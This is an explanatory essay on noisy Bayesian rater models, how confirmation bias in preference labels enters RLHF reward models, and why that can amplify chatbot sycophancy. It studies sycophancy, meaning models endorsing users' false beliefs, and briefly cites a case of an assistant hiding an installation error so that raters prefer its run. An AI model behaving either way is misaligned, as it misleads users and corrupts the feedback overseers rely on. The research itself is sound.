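# Noisy Bayesian raters: why uncertain judges favour answers they already believe, and how AI training amplifies this

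## Preference labels, prior beliefs and confirmation bias

A noisy Bayesian rater judges which of two answers is better by combining a prior belief about the subject with an imperfect check of the answers. The verdict may also contain random error, for example from a lapse of attention. No single paper introduced the idea. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have each built such models, mostly to work out how a sensible person should treat evidence that conflicts with what they already think.

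The models are relevant to AI because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. If raters favour answers that fit what they already believed, that bias enters the training data, and the trained chatbot can end up much more biased than the raters were.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

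To collect a preference label, developers show a rater a prompt and two answers, and the rater records which answer is better. In an early Anthropic interface, raters held a conversation with the model and rated each pair of answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie. Training then used only which answer they preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, a label only ranks one answer against the other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not the correct one. It may have been chosen because it was clearer or less wrong than the alternative.

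The rater is not always the person who asked the question. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, ordinary users vote on pairs of answers, whereas the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined both datasets and a third in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, and found a weak average preference for the more agreeable answer.

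Suppose a user repeats the popular belief that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and asks whether there is any point in teaching one to come to a signal at feeding time. One answer agrees that a goldfish's memory lasts only about three seconds, so the lesson will not stick. The other says that the three-second memory is a myth, that goldfish remember for months, and that the training is worth a try. Both answers are equally long, fluent and polite, and neither cites anything. The second answer is correct. Live Science's *Do goldfish really have a 3-second memory?* calls the saying a complete myth and reports, from the fish-cognition researcher Culum Brown, that goldfish memories span weeks, months and even years. Language models can repeat the myth without any hint from the user. When Lambert asked two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish,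 one poem included the line "Three seconds of memory, they say".

Once developers have many labels, they fit the reward model, also called a preference model, as in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number for each answer. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most often under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. This step doesn't check whether answers are correct, so if raters tend to choose the affirming answer, it gets the higher score.

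In the last step the language model serves as what researchers in reinforcement learning call a policy, a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. The model as it stands before this step is the base policy. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, developers also penalize the model for straying from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training should maximize, for each prompt, as

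average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. β sets the optimization pressure, so a larger β gives the penalty less weight and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. In Lambert's textbook, β instead multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means a weaker push.

Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means more pressure.

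RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one. AI judges produce many of the remaining labels, although Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference labels therefore matter most where no program can check the answer, and on many of those questions a rater working through a queue cannot check much of it either.

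### Bayes' rule and calibrated priors

Bayes' rule says how a belief should change when evidence arrives. Let H be a claim and D a piece of evidence. In its simplest form the rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where P(H) is the prior, the probability that the judge gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(H | D) is the probability afterwards. Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form:

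odds after = odds before × P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

On this scale prior belief and evidence are quantities of the same kind, and the judge simply adds them.

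Suppose a visitor thinks the odds that a museum is open on Mondays are 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%). A passer-by, who is right three times in four whether the museum is open or shut, says it is open. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the probability rises to 86%. If the passer-by had said it was shut, the ratio would have been 1/3, the odds 2 to 3 and the probability 40%. In natural logarithms, the visitor's odds start at 0.69 and move up or down by the same amount, 1.10, although the probability rises by 19 percentage points in one case and falls by 27 in the other. Log-odds are therefore a better scale for judging whether somebody has weighed the evidence on both sides fairly.

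Evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 should barely change a belief, however well it fits the claim. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review of the psychological literature, describes how people often ask only whether an observation fits the hypothesis they favour and forget to ask whether it would fit the rival just as well. The confident tone of the affirming goldfish answer fits the hypothesis that the answer is true, but it should not change anyone's mind if false answers from chatbots sound equally confident.

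Bayes' rule does not specify where a prior comes from. A minimal requirement is that the prior be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the claims the judge holds at 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is a property of the judge's beliefs as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is true. A calibrated judge is wrong about one in five of the claims held at 80%, and the goldfish myth may be among them without any fault in the judge's reasoning.

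How well calibrated a judge appears also depends on which claims are counted. A judge who is well calibrated on everyday questions will look badly overconfident on a list of popular misconceptions, because its compiler chose false claims that many people believe.

### The forms of confirmation bias

Nickerson defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis under consideration. The term usually implies that people do this without noticing, unlike a barrister who deliberately argues one side of a case, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The definition is broad, and *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several behaviours that share the name.

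Biased evaluation means judging evidence against one's view more critically than evidence for it. For example, a rater who believes the goldfish myth might mark down an answer that corrects it for citing no source, but not mark down an answer that affirms it and also cites none. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed the same set of studies on capital punishment to students who were strongly for it and students who were strongly against it. Each group rated the studies that supported its view as better.

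Biased assimilation means changing one's belief less in response to evidence against it than to equally strong evidence for it. The museum visitor would have shown it by moving up by 1.10 on hearing "open" but down by only half that on hearing "shut" from the same passer-by. The students in the 1979 study also reported that the studies they agreed with had influenced them more. Psychologists often use the two terms interchangeably, as Pilgrim and colleagues note, but grading evidence is different from changing one's mind. For example, a rater could call the correcting answer badly argued and still become less sure of their belief about goldfish.

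Belief perseverance is the reluctance to give up a belief when evidence contradicts it and, in the classic cases, when none of its original support remains. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave participants made-up scores on a task. The participants kept the opinions they had formed of their own performance even after the experimenters told them the scores were made up.

Selective search happens before there is any evidence to weigh. In Taber and Lodge (2006), people with strong views on gun control or affirmative action could choose what to read, and they chose sources likely to agree with them. A rater with time to look up only one thing about goldfish makes a similar choice.

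Pilgrim and colleagues treat attitude polarisation as a further form, in which people on opposite sides see the same evidence and move further apart.

A defence of one form of confirmation bias does not carry over to the others. Looking harder at an unlikely claim is often sensible, and Lord, Ross and Lepper said so of the students in their study. They objected when the students, having graded the evidence by their beliefs, used it to strengthen those same beliefs. Keeping an opinion after learning that its only basis was made up is harder still to excuse. The word "bias" adds to the confusion because psychologists use it both for a leaning in one direction and for a departure from some standard of rational reasoning, and a judge can have the first without the second.

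### Sycophancy, and a rater who wants only the truth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false. Sharma and colleagues similarly describe it as giving responses that match user beliefs rather than truthful ones, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) calls a popular definition in the literature. Some researchers also use the word for flattery and excessive emotional validation.

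The narrower sense of sycophancy needs two restrictions to be usable. A model that tells everyone that goldfish forget within three seconds, whether or not they hinted at believing it, is mistaken rather than sycophantic, and Shapira and colleagues exclude such failures of competence from their definition. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

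An obvious link between confirmation bias in raters and sycophancy in models is that people like to hear that they are right. Raters may also prefer agreement out of kindness. But a rater can enjoy being confirmed, or want to spare a user's feelings, without holding any view on which answer is true, so these reasons differ from the one at issue here. Nickerson similarly distinguishes motivated confirmation bias, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated kind that appears even when they have no stake in the matter. The unmotivated kind is well documented, and he finds it harder to understand in common-sense terms.

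The goldfish rater's bias can be unmotivated. This rater does not keep fish, will never meet the user, and sincerely tries to pick the more accurate answer. Both answers read well, and the rater has no time to look anything up. But the rater has heard since childhood that goldfish have a three-second memory, so they choose the answer that affirms it because it seems more likely to be correct. The resulting label rewards the false answer even though the rater judged honestly.

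To reduce sycophancy, developers have considered having one person write the prompt and another label the answers. This would keep the user's vanity from affecting the label, but it would not correct for a belief that both people share. The goldfish saying is an example, since Brown told Live Science that it is much the same around the world.

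## How a rater combines prior belief with a noisy check

The goldfish rater chose the affirming answer because it seemed more likely to be correct. Whether that was a good decision depends on how confident the rater was beforehand and how reliably they could check the answer. With one number for each, we can calculate which answer the rater should choose and how much anyone else can learn from the choice.

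### The model

Let H be the claim that a goldfish's memory lasts about three seconds. One answer affirms H, the other denies it, and they are otherwise equally good. The rater starts with a prior probability p that H is true, then makes a quick check, such as looking for an error in the reasoning or trying to remember a documentary about fish. The check points to the correct answer with probability q, so it is worthless if q is 0.5 and never wrong if q is 1. For simplicity, q is the same whether H is true or false, and the rater knows its value.

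Economists use almost the same model to study how people learn from each other's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe people choosing between two actions, only one of which is rewarded. Each person receives a private signal that is right more than half the time, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action more likely to be rewarded. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a more general version for RLHF, in which raters cannot see everything an AI system did. The rater forms a belief about what happened from whatever is visible, and tends to prefer the run that looks better under that belief. In one of their examples, an assistant hits an error while installing software and hides the error message. The rater prefers this run to one where the error is visible.

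In the goldfish case, a check that favours H has probability q if H is true and 1 − q if H is false, so its likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q). As with the museum visitor, a contrary result moves the log-odds by the same amount in the other direction, which gives

posterior log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) ± log(q/(1 − q))

with a plus for a favourable check and a minus for an adverse one.

An adverse check overturns the belief if it brings the log-odds below zero, which requires log(q/(1 − q)) to be larger than log(p/(1 − p)). Because log(x/(1 − x)) increases with x, this happens only if q is larger than p. A rater who is 80% sure should therefore change sides only if the check is more than 80% reliable.

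Suppose the rater is 80% sure of the goldfish claim (p = 0.8) and the check is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7). The prior odds are 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. A favourable check raises the odds to 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%. An unfavourable check lowers them to 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The natural log of the odds starts at 1.39 and moves up or down by 0.85. The rater gives evidence for and against the claim the same weight, so there is no biased assimilation, but they still believe the claim after either result.

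However, a second, independent adverse check of the same quality would lower the odds to 0.73 to 1, a probability of 42%, and the rater should then prefer the correction.

### Why ignoring the prior costs accuracy

If a rater's prior is calibrated, setting it aside and judging only by the check makes the labels worse, even though it might seem fairer. Of 100 claims that a calibrated rater believes with 80% confidence, 80 are true and 20 are false. A check that is right 70% of the time divides them as follows.

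| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check favours the claim | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Check goes against the claim | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A rater who always follows the check correctly labels 56 true claims and 14 false ones, 70 in all. A rater who always follows the prior labels 80 correctly. The two disagree only in the 38 cases where the check indicates that the claim is false. In those cases, switching from the prior to the check would correct 14 labels but make 24 correct ones wrong.

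People reason like this all the time without anyone calling it a bias. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a friend who reports a coyote outside her house in Berkeley. The writer would believe her, because coyotes live in the nearby hills. If she reported a polar bear, the writer would assume that she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The friend is equally reliable in both cases, and only the prior differs. According to the essay, the polar bear report should still make one slightly less sure that no polar bears are nearby.

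With a single check that has only two possible results, the best accuracy a rater can reach is the larger of p and q, so a weak check adds nothing to a strong prior. Such a check is a little artificial, because real checks leave stronger and weaker impressions. Suppose these impressions follow a bell curve, and the check would still be right 70% of the time for a rater with no prior. A rater who is 80% sure the claim is true then does best to choose the correction only when the impression is more than four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This rater gets about 82% of labels right, slightly more than the 80% they would get from the prior alone. But when the claim is false, they still prefer the affirming answer about 79% of the time.

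### What the label leaves out

With the two-result check, a rater who picks the more likely answer chooses the affirming one whether the result is favourable or adverse. The label therefore reflects only what the rater already believed. The check correctly gave an adverse result for 14 false claims in the table, but none of those results reaches the training data.

Bikhchandani and colleagues say that an information cascade occurs when it is best for people to act the same way regardless of their private information. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the private signals behind them. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her own signal points against it. When each signal is right 70% of the time, and Bob tosses a coin if his signal contradicts Ann's choice, the two adoptions make it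 about 75% likely that adopting is correct. Carol's 70% signal is too weak to outweigh that, and because she adopts either way, nobody after her learns what it was. The goldfish rater is in Carol's position, except that the rater's belief comes from a familiar saying instead of two other people's decisions.

The label also doesn't show how well the rater reasoned. Suppose two raters are 80% confident in a belief, and a check goes against it. One lowers their confidence to 63%, as Bayes' rule requires, while the other ignores the check. Both still choose the affirming answer, so a developer who sees only the labels cannot tell which one shows biased assimilation.

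Forensic scientists have argued over a similar trade-off. Suppose a fingerprint examiner learns that the suspect has confessed. The confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it doesn't change how similar two prints should look, whether they come from the same finger or different ones. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calls such information task-irrelevant. Examiners who use it may well be right more often. But the jury also hears about the confession and may count it twice, once directly and once through the examiner's conclusion.

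Thompson estimated the loss by fitting a model to data from a study of fingerprint examiners. The examiners declared a match only when two prints were very similar, and a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same source as for prints from different sources. If knowledge of the case led an examiner to lower the threshold slightly, from 2.97 to 2.75 standard deviations above the average similarity of prints from different sources, the ratio would fall to around 250. At a threshold of 2, the examiner would identify 88% of true matches, but the ratio would be only 38.7, making each declared match much weaker evidence.

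Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, discuss an extreme case from the psychologist Jeff Kukucka. A person with no training in fingerprints could reach a respectable accuracy by learning the DNA result first and always agreeing with it, but their opinion would not count as independent evidence. The same is largely true of the rater who labels 80 claims in 100 correctly without ever letting the check affect a label.

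Some forensic scientists reply that examiners should use whatever makes them more accurate, and they cite an experiment in which knowing the DNA result sometimes made fingerprint experts more reliable. Sikorski and Gebharter accept that this can happen, and acknowledge that nobody has directly tested how such knowledge affects verdicts, although a simulation study supports the worry. Both sides can be right because they have different uses of the examiner's opinion in mind. The extra accuracy would be worth having if that opinion were the final decision, but someone who is going to combine it with other evidence needs to know what the examiner saw.

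Developers pool preference labels by the thousand, so these labels are of the second kind. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the advice that forensic experts should report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the judge and jury. A rater who can only mark one answer as better cannot report the evidence separately from their prior.

### From belief to label

Always picking the more likely answer gives the most accurate labels, but people are rarely so consistent. Raters may instead choose in proportion to their posterior, which psychologists call probability matching. A rater who is 63% sure of the claim would then pick the affirming answer 63% of the time.

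Suppose the claim is false, as it is for goldfish. The check is then adverse 70% of the time and favourable 30% of the time, and the chance that a proportional rater prefers the false answer is

0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.71

If the claim were true, the same rater would prefer the affirming answer 82% of the time. The label therefore preserves a little of the check's evidence. A label in favour of the correction is about 1.6 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, compared with a ratio of 2.33 for the check itself. The rater's inconsistency also lowers their accuracy. Only 71% of their labels are correct, barely more than if they followed the check alone.

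Raters also make careless mistakes, whichever rule they follow. Suppose a rater's attention lapses on one pair in ten, and they choose at random. The table gives the results for claims that a calibrated rater believes with 80% confidence, with a check that is right 70% of the time.

| Labelling rule | Prefers affirming answer if claim is true | Prefers affirming answer if claim is false | Labels correct overall |
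|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the check alone | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Pick the likelier answer | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Pick in proportion to the posterior | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| Pick the likelier answer, with slips | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Pick in proportion, with slips | 79% | 69% | 69% |

Slips move every preference closer to 50%, but they don't restore any information from the check. With slips, a rater who would otherwise pick the answer they think is more likely favours the correction on 5% of pairs, whether the claim is true or false.

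A rater who follows the proportional rule behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, because a probability is the logistic function of its own log-odds. The difference in score between the affirming and the correcting answer is the posterior log-odds. A prior of 80% adds 1.39 to that difference before the rater has checked anything. Lang and colleagues also use a logistic rule, but they apply it to the difference in expected value between the two options, multiplied by a constant. When the constant is large, the rater nearly always picks the option that seems better, and when it is close to zero, the rater picks each option about half the time.

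### Random errors and errors with a direction

Researchers who study mistakes in preference data usually leave the rater's prior beliefs out of their models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator treats some pairs carefully and labels the rest by a coin flip. It cites several studies that estimate noise above 20% in many preference datasets. A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), adds a version in which lower commitment shrinks the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model, which moves the annotator's choices towards 50–50.

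Under either assumption, carelessness can weaken a preference but never reverse it. The goldfish rater's mistake is different, because they are attentive and still prefer the wrong answer most of the time. Both papers also use a different standard for a good label, since they treat a careful annotator's label as a draw from the population's preferences. If most of the population believes the goldfish myth, careful annotators will reproduce it, and paying them to be more careful will only make their labels agree with it more consistently.

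Two raters can have the same error rate and need different remedies. Suppose each is wrong on 20 pairs in 100. The first makes mistakes at random, so if they labelled the goldfish pair many times, they would choose the correct answer about four times in five. The second always follows a calibrated 80% prior, so all 20 mistakes fall on the claims that happen to be false, and they would get the goldfish pair wrong every time.

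Corrections for random errors therefore don't work for errors caused by a rater's prior beliefs. Many were designed for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which adjusts the training objective for a known rate of flipped labels, and reported clearly better results than ordinary DPO on noisy data. But knowing that 20% of labels are flipped on average doesn't identify which pairs are wrong.

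*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modelling belief-driven error. It objects that most methods assume equal error rates in both directions, whereas an annotator might favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. It allows one error rate for pairs in which the first answer is better and another for pairs in which the second is better. It proves that the two rates have the same effect on training as a single average rate, because swapping the order of the answers reverses the label. In one illustration, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and error rates of 0% on those pairs and 50% on the rest average to 10%. However, these error rates depend on the position of the better answer, not on what it says, and both must be below 50%. On false claims that a rater initially believes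 with 80% confidence, the error rate exceeds that limit, at 71% under the proportional rule and 100% under the likelier-answer rule.

Simulations by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest that label errors distort what DPO learns more when they depend on a feature of the answers than when they are random. The researchers reversed between 10% and 40% of labels, either at random or in a way that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the preference DPO learned and the true one. The angle averaged 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) with random reversals and 0.591 radians (about 34 degrees) with reversals linked to the feature. Correcting for the overall flip rate with rDPO reduced the total error but left both angles practically unchanged.

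Luo and colleagues' method reduces the weight of labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts. It did best on the feature-linked reversals, but only brought the angle down to 0.566. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and their theory requires that fit to point in the right direction. They note that even a minority of reversals can prevent this if the reversals depend on a feature. "Agrees with what most people think" is also a feature of an answer, although the feature in the simulations was not a belief.

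In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider whether stress changes what raters reward. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave like noise and average out as the dataset grows. A persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the raters never influence each other. The stress effect is still a hypothesis, but the statistical argument applies equally to shared beliefs. Shapira and colleagues likewise treat rater bias as a tendency to favour agreement, not as random error.

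### Predictions and limits

In this model, raters should rely less on their beliefs as checks improve. If a proportional rater is 80% confident in a false claim, they prefer the false answer 80% of the time with a worthless check, 71% with one that is right 70% of the time, 37% at 90% reliability and 5% at 99%. A rater who picks the likelier answer always chooses the false one until the check is 80% reliable. Just beyond that point, they choose it only when the check misleads them, about one time in five. More time, better sources or expert knowledge should therefore reduce the effect, though an improvement may not change any labels if the check's reliability, q, stays below the rater's prior confidence, p.

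The effect should also grow with the rater's confidence. If the check is right 70% of the time, a proportional rater with no prior opinion prefers the false answer 42% of the time. This rises to 71% if the rater starts out 80% confident in the false answer, and to 92% if the rater starts out 95% confident.

The model also predicts that ratings depend on the rater's own belief, not the user's, which helps to separate belief from kindness. A rater who knows that goldfish remember for months should favour the correction, even though the user would rather hear the myth, but one who wants to spare the user's feelings might still choose the affirming answer.

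Whether a rater should use their prior depends on how well calibrated it is. If only 60% of the claims that a rater believes with 80% confidence are true, following the belief gives 60% correct labels and following the check gives 70%. The rater would then do better to ignore their belief, but cannot know this by introspection. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* describes someone who rejects all evidence for vaccines as attempting normal reasoning and failing, because she has somehow acquired a very strong prior on a false statement and gives new evidence too little weight. Only the underweighting of evidence is a fault in how she updates.

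Even a calibrated prior does not protect against sycophancy, which by definition involves false beliefs. Cases of sycophancy therefore exclude the 80 true claims that justified relying on the prior. If the rater shares the user's false belief, picking the answer that seems more likely gives the wrong label every time.

The rater may also misjudge how reliable the check is. Someone who treats a 90% reliable check as 70% reliable will stick with an 80% belief and be right 80% of the time, when following the check would make them right 90% of the time. The simple model fixes q in advance, so it leaves out anything the rater infers about whoever wrote the answer.

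The accuracy argument applies only if the task is to pick the answer that is more likely to be true. Developers sometimes want to know which answer is better reasoned or better supported. The rater's belief about goldfish is then mostly irrelevant in Thompson's sense, because it does not change how well either answer is argued. A true conclusion is some evidence of good reasoning, but people often argue badly for things that are true. On reasoning alone, the two goldfish answers are nearly tied. If the interface does not allow ties, the rater's belief about goldfish may still decide the choice.

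## How agreement raises a judge's trust in the source

The raters considered so far knew how reliable their check was and had no opinion of whoever wrote the answers. In practice, someone reading an unfamiliar answer also forms a view of how much its author knows, and existing beliefs affect that view too. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably infer that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement, even if the reader badly wants the story to be true.

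### From the report to the source

A judge who thinks a claim is probably true should expect good sources to assert it more often than poor ones, because good sources are right more often. Hearing a source assert the claim is therefore some evidence that the source is good.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a media firm reports which of two states of the world is true, and a reader gives one of them, R, a prior probability θ. A high-quality firm always knows the true state and reports it. A normal firm gets a signal that is right with probability π, between 0.5 and 1. We assume for now that it reports the signal honestly, although a firm that knows how readers judge it may not.

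A high-quality firm reports R only if R is true, which the reader thinks has probability θ. A normal firm reports R if R is true and its signal is right, or if R is false and its signal is wrong. The likelihood ratio for "high quality" after a report of R is therefore

P(reports R | high quality) / P(reports R | normal) = θ / [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)]

If θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8, the ratio is 0.7/0.62, or 1.13. A reader who started with even odds that the firm was high quality now puts the probability at 53%. If the firm reports the other state, the ratio is 0.3/0.38, or 0.79, and the probability falls to 44%.

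Dividing the top and bottom by θ gives 1/[(2π − 1) + (1 − π)/θ], which increases with θ. The more strongly readers already believe R, the more highly they rate a firm that reports R, and the less highly they rate one that reports the opposite. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove a more general lemma that also covers normal firms that sometimes misreport, as long as they make both reports some of the time. A reader with no opinion (θ = 0.5) learns nothing about an honest firm's quality from its report.

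Disagreement can lower a judge's trust in a source much more than agreement can raise it. Disagreeing with a near-certain belief can reduce trust almost to zero, while agreement never multiplies the odds by more than 1/π, which is 1.25 here, because a normal firm would usually get an obvious truth right too.

If the reader's belief is false, this reasoning favours the worse source. A high-quality firm then contradicts the reader every time and ends up at 44%, while a normal firm does so only four times in five and averages 46%.

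### Witnesses who guess and witnesses who mislead

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two similar models of testimony from philosophy. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one is no more accurate than a coin toss. This is the same as setting π to 0.5 in the formula above, which reduces the ratio to 2θ. Trust rises if the judge already thought the claim more likely true than false, and falls if the judge thought it more likely false. The changes are larger than in Gentzkow and Shapiro's example because good and poor sources differ more in accuracy.

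| Judge's prior for the claim | Trust after agreement / disagreement, if poor sources are right 80% of the time | Trust after agreement / disagreement, if poor sources guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 70% | 53% / 44% | 58% / 38% |
| 80% | 54% / 38% | 62% / 29% |
| 95% | 55% / 18% | 66% / 9% |

Bovens and Hartmann also allow an unreliable witness to favour one report over another. If such a witness would assert the claim with probability a, the ratio becomes θ/a. An unlikely claim can then raise trust if an unreliable witness would have been even less likely to assert it.

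This helps to explain "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, the name that *Testimony*, a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), gives to cases where several independent witnesses make an implausible report more convincing than a plausible one. Suppose each witness to a robbery is equally likely to be reliable or guessing. If the getaway car was equally likely to be light or dark, one witness who says "dark" raises the probability that it was dark from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the car could instead have been any of ten equally likely colours, one witness who says "orange" raises the probability from 10% to only 55%, but a second raises it to 93%, because two people who were guessing would rarely pick the same colour out of ten. The argument requires independent witnesses, so it gives little support to an odd claim that appears in two answers from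 the same language model.

Olsson's model, developed with Angere, treats reliability as a scale from always right to always wrong, and spreads the judge's belief over the whole scale. Collins and colleagues call a source in the lower half anti-reliable, meaning that its claims are evidence for the opposite. Their example is a used-car dealer who says one vehicle is better than another. A judge who considers every level of accuracy equally likely expects a new source to be right half the time. If the source then contradicts a belief the judge holds at 70%, its expected accuracy falls to 43%, and its next claim should slightly lower the judge's belief in what it asserts. This cannot happen in the coin-tossing version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, where the worst possible source is merely uninformative. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compared the models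 in simulations and found surprising similarities as well as differences.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

Bayes' rule updates a judge's trust in the source and belief in the claim at the same time, by keeping a probability for every combination of source and claim. It would be circular to grade the source by its claim first and then accept the claim because the source is good. The table uses the earlier numbers: a prior of 70%, even odds that the source is good, and an ordinary source that is right 80% of the time.

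| | Before the report | After the source asserts the claim | After the source denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good source, claim true | 35% | 53% | 0% |
| Good source, claim false | 15% | 0% | 44% |
| Ordinary source, claim true | 35% | 42% | 21% |
| Ordinary source, claim false | 15% | 5% | 35% |

Adding the rows in which the claim is true gives the judge's belief in it after the report, which rises from 70% to 95% if the source asserts the claim and falls to 21% if the source denies it. Either report changes the odds by a factor of nine because the judge initially expected the source to be right 90% of the time. The trust the source gains by agreeing doesn't affect this change. A sceptic who gave the claim only a 30% chance, but had the same initial opinion of the source, would also multiply the odds by nine on hearing the claim asserted, even though they would trust the source less afterwards.

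A judge can therefore show biased evaluation without biased assimilation. They may reasonably think worse of a source for contradicting them, but they should still give its report full weight.

The two judges should give different weight to the source's next claim. If it concerns an unrelated subject, the believer should multiply the odds by about 9.6 and the sceptic by about 7.9. Hahn and Harris (2014) use source reliability to dispute the "neutral evidence principle", which holds that evidence should be equally strong for everyone, whatever their prior beliefs. They argue that people with opposing views may differ in how reliable they consider a source, and so in how strong they find its evidence. In the model above, this is correct for people who already trust the source to different degrees, perhaps because of something it said earlier. People who trusted the source equally before its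 first report should still give that report the same weight.

The joint update is coherent as long as the judge counts each report once and remembers how their beliefs about the claim and the source depend on each other. In the table, a source that has asserted the claim can be good only if the claim is true, so a judge who later learns that the claim was false has to conclude that the source is ordinary. A judge who stores the two beliefs separately loses this connection and may count the same belief twice.

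Coherent judges can still reach false conclusions. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation by Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned from the world and from each other, and revised their opinions of each other's reliability as they did so. Most reached the truth, but some came to believe a falsehood and distrust everyone who disagreed. Hahn and Harris conclude that such polarisation need not make people less accurate overall. That is a fair defence of revising trust this way, but the method, like a calibrated prior, does little to prevent sycophancy.

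### Scientists who judge a study by its result

Koehler applied this reasoning to science in 1993. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Koehler argued that a rational account of belief change must include beliefs about how reliable a source is, so it can be reasonable to judge unlikely evidence more harshly. A surprising result is then a reason to suspect a flaw in the study, even one the write-up does not mention.

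*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment in which Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies with high-quality or low-quality evidence. Participants gave better ratings to studies that agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's lemma predicts. Since the issues were invented, participants had little reason to be attached to either side.

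Koehler's other experiment, described in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), tested scientists on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception (ESP). Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and roughly 74 (38%) and 39 (30%) replied. Each received a made-up report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to identify a picture that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere. The result was positive or negative, and the methods were good or bad in respects such as randomisation, the separation of sender and receiver, and blind judging. Some parapsychologists received a version without results. The scientists answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and added written comments.

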